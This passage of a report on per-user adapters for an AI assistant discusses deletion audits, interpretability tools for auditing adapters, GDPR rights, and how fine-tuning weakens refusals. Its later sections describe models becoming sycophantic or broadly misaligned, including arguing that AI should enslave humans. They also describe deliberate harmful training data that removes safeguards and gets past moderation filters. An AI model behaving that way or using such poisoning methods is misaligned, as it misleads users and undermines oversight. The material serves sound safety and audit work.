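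No proof about a computation can rule out a second copy of a file, since copying leaves the original unchanged, so somebody has to check in person. European data protection authorities can demand access to a company's premises and equipment, and an inspector can compare the inventory with what is on the servers, restore a backup and interview engineers. An inspection takes staff time and can miss a deliberately hidden copy, but lying to an inspector is riskier than sending a user a false email saying their data is gone.

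*TrustErase* (2026) proposes a more permanent arrangement in which an outside authority trains the model and distributes secret components to providers. The authority later checks each provider's low-rank weights against its own reference and compares how the two behave. A regulator is unlikely to do this for every assistant on the market.

### What a regulator could reasonably demand

For Ines's own adapter, nobody needs a statistical test of forgetting. A regulator could ask the provider for:

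1. an inventory of every copy of the file, identified by digest, with the time of each deletion or of the destruction of its encryption key;
2. digests showing that her account now runs on the base model and current shared parts, with no personal adapter;
3. the list of accounts in the nightly training job, without hers;
4. a trial restoration of a backup, to show that the deletion log removes her file again.

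All of this takes little effort, and a provider could produce most of it automatically. An inspector can check a random sample of deletions instead of every one. Behavioural tests are still useful for finding mistakes, such as a forgotten cache that keeps serving the old adapter.

For shared weights, the provider needs to give evidence about training. If it retrained the team adapter or the component that everyone uses, it should show that it started from a base model whose digest predates Ines's data, that her records are missing from a training list it deposited before the run, and that replaying randomly chosen parts of the run matches the log. It also has to account for copies of her text in other people's files, since a list without her account number can still contain her words. Cryptographic proofs take too much computation to demand at this scale, but it is reasonable to ask a provider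 that already has attested hardware to use it.

If the provider edited the weights instead, a regulator should ask for membership inference over many of Ines's messages, questions to the model in several wordings and languages, and canary tests if anyone planted canaries before training. The provider should repeat these tests on the compressed model that users get and after a short round of unrelated training, comparing the results with a retrained model where practical. A failed test would show that the removal didn't work. If the model passes every test, the provider can tell Ines that these tests found no trace of her data, but not that it has erased the data.

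## Finding out what a user's copy has learned

Suppose Ines keeps her adapter and asks the provider what the adapter has learned about her. This audit is harder than checking a deletion, because the tester doesn't know in advance what to look for. The provider can start with the data used to train the adapter, then compare the assistant's answers with and without the adapter. If that isn't enough, it can examine how the adapter changes the model's activations, or try to interpret the adapter's weights directly.

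### A record for every update

The cheapest tool is a record that the provider writes each time it updates an adapter. For one night, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Adapter | Ines's file number, version 164, digest of the new file |
| Parent checkpoint | Version 163 and its digest, plus the digest of the base model |
| Data | Numbers and digests of the six conversations used, and of two that a filter left out |
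| Consent | Version 3 of the request, own adapter only, given on 10 January |
| Code | Version of the training program, its settings and the random seed |
| Test results | Name and version of each test, with the scores before and after the update |
| Outcome | In service from 02:14 on 23 June |

The provider can use the record to tell Ines whether a particular conversation trained her adapter and which consent covered it. The record contains no text from her chats, so it isn't another copy of them.

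Finding the night an unwanted habit began also helps. By 1 October there are 264 versions. If the habit persisted once it appeared, the provider can test the middle version, rule out half of the remaining versions and repeat, which takes at most nine tests. It can rebuild a version it no longer has from the recorded data, code and seed, provided the conversations still exist.

The record can't show what the adapter inferred. Ines avoids alcohol because of her epilepsy medication, and she often asks for restaurants with good alcohol-free drinks. Suppose the assistant starts recommending support groups for recovering alcoholics. Every conversation in the record is accurate and none mentions a drinking problem, so somebody has to examine the adapter to find the mistake.

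### Questions put to the adapted model

The provider can give the assistant the same prompts with and without the adapter and compare the answers. Ordinary requests, such as "Plan my Friday evening", are more useful than asking the assistant what it knows about Ines, because models are poor at describing their own training. Goel, Kim and colleagues (*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, 2025) trained models that each had a favourite topic and asked them what it was. The answers scored 1.21 on a scale from 1 to 5, and twenty ordinary questions raised the score only to 1.38.

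Those models mentioned their topic only after a secret code, so an adapter not trained to hide what it has learned should be easier to question. Even so, skilled auditors can miss a lot. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes auditing games in which teams had to find 52 biases in a model, and some failed after tens of hours of work.

Rare habits are especially hard to find because they may appear only once in thousands of answers. Logit diff amplification, one of the methods *Diff Mining* describes, exaggerates them. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. For every possible next token, the program calculates

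amplified logit = adapted logit + α × (adapted logit − base logit)

and generates text from the result. Suppose the adapter raises the probability of the word "sober" at some point in an answer from 0.01 to 0.1 percent. With α = 2, it rises to about 9 percent, so the auditor would probably see it within a few dozen attempts. The amplified text shows in which direction the adapter pushes the assistant, but not how often Ines would notice.

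### Differences in activations

An adapter also changes the model's activations, even when the answer stays the same. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that these changes can reveal the training topic. They ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 random web texts and calculated the average difference at each of the first five tokens:

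δ = average of (h_tuned − h_base)

Here h stands for the activations at the middle layer. The researchers interpreted δ in two ways. They inserted it into a neutral prompt to see which words the model predicted, and they added it to the model's activations while it generated text, which made the text more like the training data. A model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers predicted "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

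An AI agent that had these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the broad topic for 91 percent of 33 test models and got most of the details right for 30 percent. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no such results identified the broad topic for 39 percent and got most of the details right for 1 percent.

These rates would probably be much lower for Ines. The method averages over random text, so it finds changes that appear whatever the text is about, and each test model had learned from material on a single theme. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the topic. Broad training on chats left little or no trace. Ines writes about emails, budgets and travel, so her adapter is closer to these two cases. The method should work better on a team adapter that learned from one project. A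 provider could also average over travel or health prompts instead of random text, though Minder and colleagues didn't test that.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) is a newer attempt to extract more from the same differences. It multiplies δ by a matrix that estimates how a small change at one layer alters the final layer, which decodes the difference by its effect on the output. It does this at every layer instead of only the middle one.

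*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares individual neurons before and after fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The adapter in the running example changes only square matrices, and the weights of such neurons are usually in other matrices, so an auditor would have to compare when the neurons fire, not just their weights.

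Persona vectors provide a narrower test, of whether the assistant's character has changed. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues instructed a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and then its opposite. They used the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases as a direction for that trait. After fine-tuning, they measured how far the model had moved in that direction. This shift had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model showed the trait. A provider can run this check automatically on every adapter, and the resulting number contains none of Ines's conversations. But the check covers only traits chosen in advance, and would miss the false idea about her drinking.

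### Describing weights and activations in words

Goel and colleagues tried to read the weight difference directly. They trained 4,760 small adapters, each with a known topic hidden behind a secret code. They then used all but 100 of these to train another adapter, which makes a fine-tuned model answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" The answers for the remaining 100 scored 4.76 out of 5.

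In a second experiment, each adapter had learned from 100 news stories about one event, and the describing adapter had to write a headline. It scored 4.22 on one model and 4.56 on another. The news adapters had rank 8, like Ines's, but hers would have learned from months of unrelated conversations.

The method fails on kinds of change it wasn't built for. The adapter that named topics scored 1.25 on news stories, and the one that wrote headlines scored 1.22 on topics. A version trained to name the secret codes got none of 100 right on any of five models. Goel and colleagues suspect that working out what triggers a behaviour is harder than describing it. An auditor might therefore learn that Ines's adapter produces advice that assumes a drinking problem, but not which of her requests trigger that advice.

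A provider could train such a tool on invented users whose traits it knows. At ten cents each, 4,760 adapters would cost less than $500 to train, though writing the conversations would cost more. This might work for the traits the provider thought to invent. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), a successor to this work, trained its tool on harmful behaviours and hidden triggers, then tested it on two behaviours of a different kind, one of which was giving glowing feedback only to Anthropic's researchers. The tool reported the two behaviours in 22 and 26 percent of cases. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies changes that nobody planted on purpose, like those in a real user's adapter.

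Other tools translate activations into text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a model to answer questions about activations inserted into its prompt. An auditor could run Ines's assistant on a dinner request, pass the activations to the oracle and ask whether they reflect any assumption about her health. The oracle recovered biographical facts that fine-tuning had put into a model, although it had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. One oracle could therefore serve all users. For a model of 8 billion weights, training took ten hours on one high-end chip and cost about $30.

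The oracle's accuracy is still modest. On models that hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier tool that looks inside models. On hidden instructions, it scored 59 percent against 52. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, which they may fail to report even when the activations contain them. If an oracle finds no health condition, that is only weak evidence that the adapter hasn't learned one.

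A question can also suggest its own answer to the oracle. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using two models that need no question. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The descriptions included traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the conversation gave clues to them. In a test audit, an agent with this tool could work out why a model misbehaved without seeing its training data, though it didn't find significantly more of the individual misbehaviours.

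The descriptions often contain false details. In one case, the tool named a historical source that the text didn't mention, although the text was about the same period. General themes and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable. False details are a serious weakness in a personal audit, because the tool could invent a diagnosis. The provider would then have a false health record about Ines, created by its own audit. The tool also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it can't cover every conversation of a million users.

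Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that translating activations into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic runs monitors in production that are based on such tools. But the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic can study a few models in depth, whereas a provider of per-user adapters has a million slightly different ones. The provider should use these tools to suggest what to test, then check each suspicion by comparing answers.

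### What the right of access covers

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles Ines to know whether the provider processes her data, for what purposes, where it got the data, who receives it and how long it keeps it. She can also demand a copy. She doesn't have to give a reason. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) lets a company refuse even a first request as abusive if it shows that the person wanted to manufacture a claim for compensation rather than learn about the processing. The company in that case said a man had systematically subscribed to newsletters, requested his data and then claimed damages.

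If the adapter is personal data, it would not be enough for the provider to send Ines the 8.4-megabyte file. In *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (C-487/21, 2023), the Court held that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly. The file is faithful, but Ines can't learn anything from a list of 4.2 million numbers.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) supports the same conclusion. A mobile phone company refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

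That ruling concerns automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as a company using Ines's adapter to decide on a loan. For an assistant that drafts her emails, it is useful mainly as an analogy, although the GDPR requires every answer to an access request to be intelligible.

The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. A provider can do this well for an adapter. For about ten cents, it can train a second version without the conversations about health, then show Ines how both versions answer the same requests.

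A good answer would therefore include Ines's conversations, a readable version of the update records, and a set of the model's answers with and without the adapter. The provider should also include the results of any audit it has already run and say how reliable they are. Whether she can demand a new audit is less clear. Article 15 covers data the provider holds, and the provider could argue that it needn't produce new analyses. She could reply that it holds the adapter, and that a copy doesn't count as one if nobody can understand it. Comparing answers is a sensible compromise because it takes little effort and shows what the adapter does without anyone having to guess what it "believes".

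### Correcting a false inference

Under Article 16, Ines can have inaccurate data corrected. She has a good case if she complains about the support groups, because the suggestions imply that she is a recovering alcoholic, and a wrong inference about a person is still personal data. For the same reason, the provider would have a weak objection if it argued that the adapter contains no statement about alcoholism, only a tendency to suggest such groups.

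The provider can't correct Ines's adapter by replacing a false sentence, because the adapter doesn't contain one. Graßhoff and colleagues note that a provider can combine unlearning with relearning to correct a model. For Ines, the provider can simply train a new adapter from the base model, either adding examples that give the real reason she avoids alcohol or leaving out the restaurant conversations. Ines should choose, because adding examples requires her to put more about her epilepsy into the training data. Afterwards, the provider should repeat the requests that led to the bad suggestions, in several wordings, and check that the suggestions no longer appear.

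Until the new adapter is ready, the assistant can be given a text note not to suggest support groups. The rule that requires the provider to tell recipients about a deletion also applies to a correction. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that the duty to inform others about published data covers erasure but not correction. If a company had published a model with the false inference in it, Ines would have a weaker claim against further spread.

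### Taking the adapter elsewhere

Article 20 lets people who gave data to one company take it to another in a common machine-readable format, if the first company processed it under consent or a contract. Ines can clearly take her conversations. European regulators' guidelines from 2017 also count data that a company observes, such as a history of use, as provided by the user, but not data it infers or derives. The adapter is the product of training, so it probably falls outside the right.

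The exclusion has limited practical effect. A new provider with a different base model couldn't use the adapter, but it could train its own on the exported conversations. If both companies use the same open model, moving the file would save a little time, and the first provider could offer this voluntarily. Ines may also obtain the file through her right of access, which does cover inferred data but doesn't guarantee a format that another company can load.

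### The privacy cost of an audit

An audit that finds more also exposes more of Ines's private life. An employee who questions Ines's adapter about her health, marriage and money may learn things she would never tell the company, and the audit report then contains another copy of them. Auditing every user thoroughly would amount to surveillance, even if the purpose was to protect them.

| Type of audit | What it finds | What it exposes | Main weakness |
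|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check of every adapter | Changes that a program can measure, such as more sycophancy | One score per user, if the program discards the text | False alarms |
| Audit with the user's permission | Errors about that person | Private details, to an auditor the user has accepted | Those who agree may not be typical |
| Audit of a random sample | Faults that affect many users | The private details of everyone in the sample | Rare faults |

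The automated check is the least intrusive, but only if staff don't investigate every alarm. With a million users and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it would wrongly flag 10,000 adapters. If staff opened each one, they would needlessly invade the privacy of 10,000 people. A program should first repeat the test with different prompts, and the provider should then ask the owner before anyone looks at the answers. The check also processes health data if the adapter contains any, so the original consent request should mention this.

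Sampling works well for common faults. If one adapter in 1,000 has a fault, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one faulty adapter. But the sample has only a 0.3 percent chance of including Ines's adapter, so it will almost certainly miss a mistake that affects only her. The provider can check for faults in the training program itself by auditing adapters trained on invented users' data, without exposing any real user's data.

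Ines is the best person to look for errors about herself because she already knows the private facts and can recognise a false claim immediately. The provider could give her a screen that shows the model's answers to her requests with and without the adapter, and let her decide whether to show any of them to an auditor.

This doesn't work as well for shared weights, where Ines's questions could reveal other people's data. Graßhoff and colleagues object to auditing such models for one person's benefit because the provider may have to collect more information about her to recognise her in the model, and its attacks on the model may expose others. They argue that collecting this information could conflict with Article 11 of the GDPR, which they read as prohibiting controllers from processing additional information solely to identify someone.

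That reading is too strict. Article 11 says that a controller isn't obliged to process additional information for this purpose if it doesn't otherwise need to identify the person. It doesn't forbid an audit, though the general duty to use no more data than necessary limits what the provider may collect. The article also lets people supply identifying information themselves. Ines could give the provider a few sentences from her chats and ask it to test the shared component for them. Article 11 doesn't justify refusing to audit her own adapter, because that adapter already carries her account name.

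## How adapting to a user weakens a model's safeguards

Adapting a model to Ines can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. An audit of what the adapter has learned about her can easily miss this change because it is unrelated to her. The developer trained the base model to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or a weapon, before releasing it. Further training can weaken these refusals even if every example is harmless. Ines would probably never notice, because she doesn't make such requests. Researchers measure the change by sending the model a fixed set of harmful requests and calculating the share it answers, called its harmful-compliance rate.

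### Ordinary data, fewer refusals

Qi and colleagues warned in 2023 that fine-tuning compromises a model's safety even when users do not intend it to. Other researchers have since found the same effect in newer models.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, studied a company that fine-tunes a model on whatever its customers upload. They taught LLaMA2-7B to refuse, using 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 requests that only looked suspicious. They then trained LoRA adapters of rank 8, the same rank as Ines's, on three kinds of harmless data. After training on 5,000 maths problems, which a content filter would have had no reason to remove, the model answered 66.0 percent of harmful requests. It answered 46.4 percent after 10,000 programming tasks and only 6.2 percent after 5,000 film reviews labelled as positive or negative.

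Fine-tuning on very little data can weaken a model's safeguards. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (September 2026) fine-tuned two models on examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. They tested each model as released and with 256 or about 10,000 extra safety examples. The table gives the harmful-compliance rate before and after fine-tuning.

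| Starting model | Before | All weights, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| with 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| with 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| with 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
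| with 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

The LoRA columns matter most for Ines. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the released versions of both models were slightly safer than before. After 5,000, every rate was higher than at the start, by less than 2 percentage points for the released version of Qwen and almost 59 for one version of Llama. Both models with 256 extra safety examples started with a perfect 0 percent, but after fine-tuning they did worse than the released versions in seven of the eight comparisons.

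The results for full fine-tuning are more dramatic but less relevant. Training all the weights on 5,000 examples cut Llama's score on a general knowledge quiz from 69 to 28 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. A provider would not release a model that damaged. With LoRA, the score fell only to 65 percent, so the model still seemed competent despite losing much of its safety. This is more worrying because everyday use would not reveal the loss.

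A low rank does not guarantee that a model stays safe. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order when they trained Qwen3-8B on the thousand riskiest examples from harmless data sets. Rank-8 LoRA adapters produced harmful-compliance rates of 41 to 71 percent, compared with 11 percent for full fine-tuning. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Their rate for full fine-tuning was a tenth of their rate for LoRA, and also a tenth of the rate Guo and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. The training settings seem to matter at least as much as the number of weights trained.

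Few studies update a model more than once. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closest to a provider's nightly updates in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, where they trained LoRA adapters on four harmless tasks in a row: general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, Llama-3.1-8B answered 44 percent of harmful requests, up from 3 percent before the training, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 37 percent, up from 2 percent. The smaller Qwen3-4B answered 17 percent. The rates varied widely between stages, so a single test at the end of such a sequence could make a model look much safer, or much less safe, than it was at earlier stages.

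### Why refusals are easy to lose

In 2025 Qi and colleagues proposed that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. A model that begins with "I'm sorry" nearly always goes on to refuse, and one that begins with "Sure, here is" usually goes on to help. The outcome then depends on a margin at the first token:

m = highest logit of a refusal word − highest logit of a compliance word

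If those two words were the only candidates, the chance of a refusal would be 1/(1 + e^(−m)). At m = 4, the model would refuse 98 percent of the time. If training lowered m by 5, to −1, it would refuse 27 percent of the time. A shift that would hardly affect most sentences can therefore turn a refusal into an answer.

Guo and colleagues tested this by making their fine-tuned Llama models begin each reply with an apology. The harmful-compliance rate fell from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the version with 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in the version with 256. An apology doesn't indicate what is harmful, so the models must have kept much of what they needed to refuse. But the second version still answered about a third of the requests after apologising, which the first words alone can't explain.

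The researchers also estimated the scores for refusal and compliance words at each layer. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose towards the end of the network, but the compliance score rose earlier and further. They conclude that training disrupts a narrow route from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. They also copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 percent of the margin. That result was nearly guaranteed, because those activations almost completely determine the next token in any model of this type.

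Alssum and colleagues describe the problem as catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites weights needed for an old one. Their main evidence is that methods designed to prevent forgetting also preserve refusals. However, several of these methods mix safety examples into the training, which would help whatever the cause. Better evidence comes from a method that uses no safety examples and only keeps the model's final activations close to their earlier values. It held harmful compliance below 5 percent on all three tasks. The forgetting explanation fits the results from Guo and colleagues only if "forgetting" means a change in behaviour rather than a loss of the underlying knowledge.

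A third explanation is conflict between gradients. The gradient of a training example shows how the weights would have to change to fit that example better. Some harmless examples push the weights in a similar direction to harmful ones, and earlier studies attributed the damage to these examples. If they were the whole cause, a provider could prevent the damage by leaving them out. Guo and colleagues tested this by selecting the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, using two published methods, and fine-tuning all of Llama's weights on them. The harmful-compliance rate was still between 53 and 71 percent, compared with 63 to 83 percent for random examples. Avoiding conflict usually helped, but in one of the six comparisons the selected examples did more harm than random ones.

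Bach and colleagues looked at the size of the gradient instead. An example has a large gradient when its answer differs greatly from the one the model would have given, and the researchers suspected that such examples undo safety training. They build on a theory that models are "elastic", meaning that further training tends to pull a model back towards its state before safety training, because the original training data is so much larger than the safety data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on sets of 3,000 harmless examples, chosen by gradient size or at random. The examples with the largest gradients raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.1 to 18.4 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for random examples and 5.8 percent for those with middling gradients.

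The elastic theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. Qwen's outputs ended up closer to those of the pretrained model with large-gradient examples (a KL divergence of 0.14) than with medium-gradient ones (0.18). The gradients also pointed back towards the pretrained weights slightly more often, but only in the last layer and with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41. Bach and colleagues call this analysis preliminary.

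The studies disagree most about which harmless examples are dangerous to train on. Bach and colleagues found that large gradients come mostly from tasks with very short answers, such as classification, because a chat model would normally write a longer answer. In Alssum and colleagues' experiment, however, the classification task did the least damage and the maths problems the most. Wang and colleagues warn that gradient methods tend to give short answers high scores, though these answers are not always more harmful. When they divided data sets into five groups by predicted risk, the earlier ranking methods almost never put the groups in the right order, and one ranked them nearly backwards for Qwen3-8B on Alpaca.

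The choice of examples clearly matters, though. Wang and colleagues ranked examples from Dolly, another public set of instructions, by risk. Training Qwen3-8B on the riskiest thousand left it with a harmful-compliance rate of 71 percent, compared with 3 percent for the least risky thousand. This seems to contradict Guo and colleagues, who found no safe selection of examples. The most likely reason is that Guo and colleagues ran their test with full fine-tuning and large steps, which may damage refusals whatever the data contains.

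### Drift that adds up

Wang and colleagues also followed the weights during training. They first fine-tuned a copy of each model on harmful data and took the difference between the two sets of weights as a "danger direction", V. At each step t of harmless training, they then measured how far the weights θ had moved that way:

p(t) = (θ_t − θ_0) · V/‖V‖

For all three models on both data sets, p rose steadily, although the data contained nothing harmful. Movement in a "safety direction", defined in a similar way, stayed close to zero.

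Safety did not decline at the same pace as the weights moved. In one run on Qwen3-8B, p rose from 0 to 6 while a score for the safety of the answers fell from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, but the score fell below 1. This fits the idea of a "safety basin", a region in which a model's weights can change without much loss of safety and outside which its refusals collapse. More data moved the model further from its starting point, and the final score was 3.8 with 3,000 examples and −0.3 with 50,000.

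A provider that updates adapters every night therefore can't conclude from a long series of reassuring results that the next update will be safe. Each update may move the weights only slightly, and the early ones may have little visible effect. The same problem applies to adapters that run together. When Ines works, the assistant adds three adapters to the base model. Suppose each moves the weights 2.5 units in the danger direction, an amount that barely affected safety in the experiment. Together they move the weights 7.5 units, which is past the point where safety began to collapse in that run. The numbers would differ for another model, but the provider can't assume that three adapters are safe together just because each was safe alone.

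### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

A model can also become worse in ways that a test of refusals doesn't cover. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on examples of an assistant that wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, for example by arguing that AI should enslave humans and by giving dangerous advice. GPT-4o did so in about a fifth of its answers to a set of selected questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The code was just as flawed, so the apparent intention behind it seems to have made the difference.

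Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They needed only one rank-1 LoRA adapter, far smaller than Ines's. Work by Giordani, also from 2025 and cited by Guo and colleagues, suggests that narrow training interferes with the few internal dimensions on which safe behaviour depends, which may link this effect to lost refusals.

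Ines's emails and travel plans are unlike these data sets, in which nearly every answer was bad in the same way. The risk is more realistic for someone who uses the assistant mainly for one dubious purpose. If a user spends months on get-rich-quick schemes and the provider trains on replies that encourage them, the adapter might make the model behave badly on other subjects too. None of these experiments used a real person's conversations, so nobody can yet say how often this would happen.

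### Growing agreement with the user

A personal adapter is meant to make answers suit its owner, but those answers aren't always right. Suppose Ines writes that she has gone six months without a seizure and plans to stop her medication. A good assistant should urge her to see her doctor first, even if she would prefer encouragement. Sycophancy here means agreeing when a correction or warning is needed.

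The main 2026 studies of personalization and sycophancy added information about the user to the prompt without changing the model's weights. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite inappropriate agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the invented user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of a different person made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message.

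The effect also depends on the role the model plays. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models randomly chosen descriptions of users and had another model compare the answers with unpersonalized ones. When the models gave personal advice, the personalized answer accepted the user's view of the problem more readily in 27 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no difference, so the models were more likely to challenge a user they had a description of. In a debate, the personalized answer was more open to the user's opinion in 70 percent of comparisons. The tone became warmer and more cautious in both roles, so a user might not notice whether the assistant was disagreeing more or less.

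Studies disagree on whether a user's profile changes a model's moral judgements. Kelley and Riedl used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and found that a profile didn't change how the models assigned blame. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used posts from the same forum and found that a profile made Gemini 2.5 Flash side with users at fault considerably more often. The profiles may explain the difference, because Kelley and Riedl assigned theirs at random, whereas those in the second study included the user's preferences. When the second study's researchers reversed a stated preference in a related test, 95 percent of the answers also switched sides.

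Personalized answers also left out useful options. In the same experiments, GPT-5.4 mentioned 87 percent of the suggestions that would have been useful when it had no information about the person, and 34 percent when it had their profile. The omissions varied with traits such as gender, age and health. If an adapter had a similar effect, Ines might gradually hear about fewer kinds of holiday or job because of her epilepsy, without ever being told anything false.

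It is still unclear whether weights have the same effect as prompts, but training can increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a model of 3 billion weights with an AI judge that rewarded values such as supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of cases, compared with 36.9 percent when the judge rewarded the opposite values. The gap was small even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce one, but it was still growing when training ended. Neither experiment adapted a model to one person.

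A per-user adapter could do worse if the provider trains it on the answers its owner liked. In data from many raters, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreeable answers, often in cases where agreement was justified. Ines's adapter would learn only from the ratings of the person the assistant is agreeing with, with no one else's to balance them. When a question calls for a frank answer, the provider can leave a profile out of the prompt, but it would have to unload an adapter entirely.

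### Deliberate attacks

The effects described so far can happen by accident, but somebody who wants to remove a model's safeguards can do so more reliably by supplying harmful training data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on such data raised compliance with harmful requests above 70 percent in several small models, and that a model with 14 billion weights was no safer. When Alssum and colleagues made only 10 percent of their training examples harmful, the rate reached between 77 and 87 percent, and the film reviews, which had done little damage on their own, were now as bad as the maths problems. They also cite a 2024 study by Halawi and colleagues in which harmful training data got past moderation filters, so screening helps but doesn't stop all such attacks.

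Per-user training gives attackers more opportunities because each user supplies nearly all the data for one set of weights. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 examples in a user's history are harmful. They make up 10 percent of the data for that user's adapter, but only one in ten million of the examples for a shared component trained on a million histories of that size. The provider also runs a million small training jobs every night, and no employee can read what goes into them.

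The attacker may be the adapter's owner, who wants an assistant that never refuses and gets one that runs on the provider's own servers. The attacker may also be a third party, since a stranger's text can end up in Ines's training data if she pastes an email or a web page into a chat. The draft consent request excludes uploaded files and connected apps from training, which removes some of these routes, but pasted text can still get in. With separate adapters, the damage stays in one user's copy, while an attack on the team adapter would affect all 40 colleagues.

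### How far the evidence applies to Ines

The experiments resemble Ines's case in their adapters and amount of data. Alssum and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used LoRA adapters of rank 8. If an average example has 100 tokens, the 500,000 tokens in her history make 5,000 examples. In the tests with instructions and maths problems, LoRA training on that many examples led to harmful-compliance rates of between 9 and 66 percent. But she would reach that number over months, while the researchers trained on all the examples at once.

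Other differences could make her adapter safer. It changes only two square matrices in each layer, and Guo and colleagues found the clearest signs of damage in a different kind of matrix. The training data may also help. It includes the assistant's replies as well as her messages, and those replies came from a model that still had its safeguards. By Bach and colleagues' reasoning, text that the model would have written anyway has small gradients and should do little harm. Her own messages are less predictable and may do more harm. The studies don't test either point on real chat histories.

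The tests are also limited by the models they used. Most had between 2 and 14 billion weights and came out between 2023 and 2025, so it is unclear whether today's much larger models lose their refusals as easily. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the riskiest examples led to a harmful-compliance rate of 55 percent in a model with 14 billion weights and 29 percent in one with 32 billion. This suggests that size may help, but *RefusalGuard* found no such benefit with harmful data. Most of the tests used English. The tests also examined the model alone, whereas a provider may run separate filters on requests and answers, and an adapter can't weaken those filters.

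The experiment by Wigbels and colleagues comes closest to Ines in the most important respect, since it trained one adapter for each of 150 real people. But it tested knowledge and individuality, not safety, and its base model was very small. The researchers note that low-rank training disturbs a model's existing behaviour less than full fine-tuning, though they still expected their adapters to follow instructions less well. Refusing harmful requests is one of the behaviours that training could disturb, and a provider could measure this by sending a set of such requests to each of 150 similar adapters.

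Until somebody publishes that test on adapters trained for months, a provider should expect ordinary use to weaken refusals in at least some users' copies. It can't predict which copies from how harmless the conversations look, because the maths problems that weakened refusals also looked harmless.

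## Testing each update before the user gets it

A provider can catch many weakened adapters by testing each nightly update before releasing it. A program screens the new conversations, trains the adapter in a way that limits drift, and tests it on harmful requests. The program then releases the new version, holds it for more tests or rejects it. Ines keeps yesterday's adapter until the new one passes.

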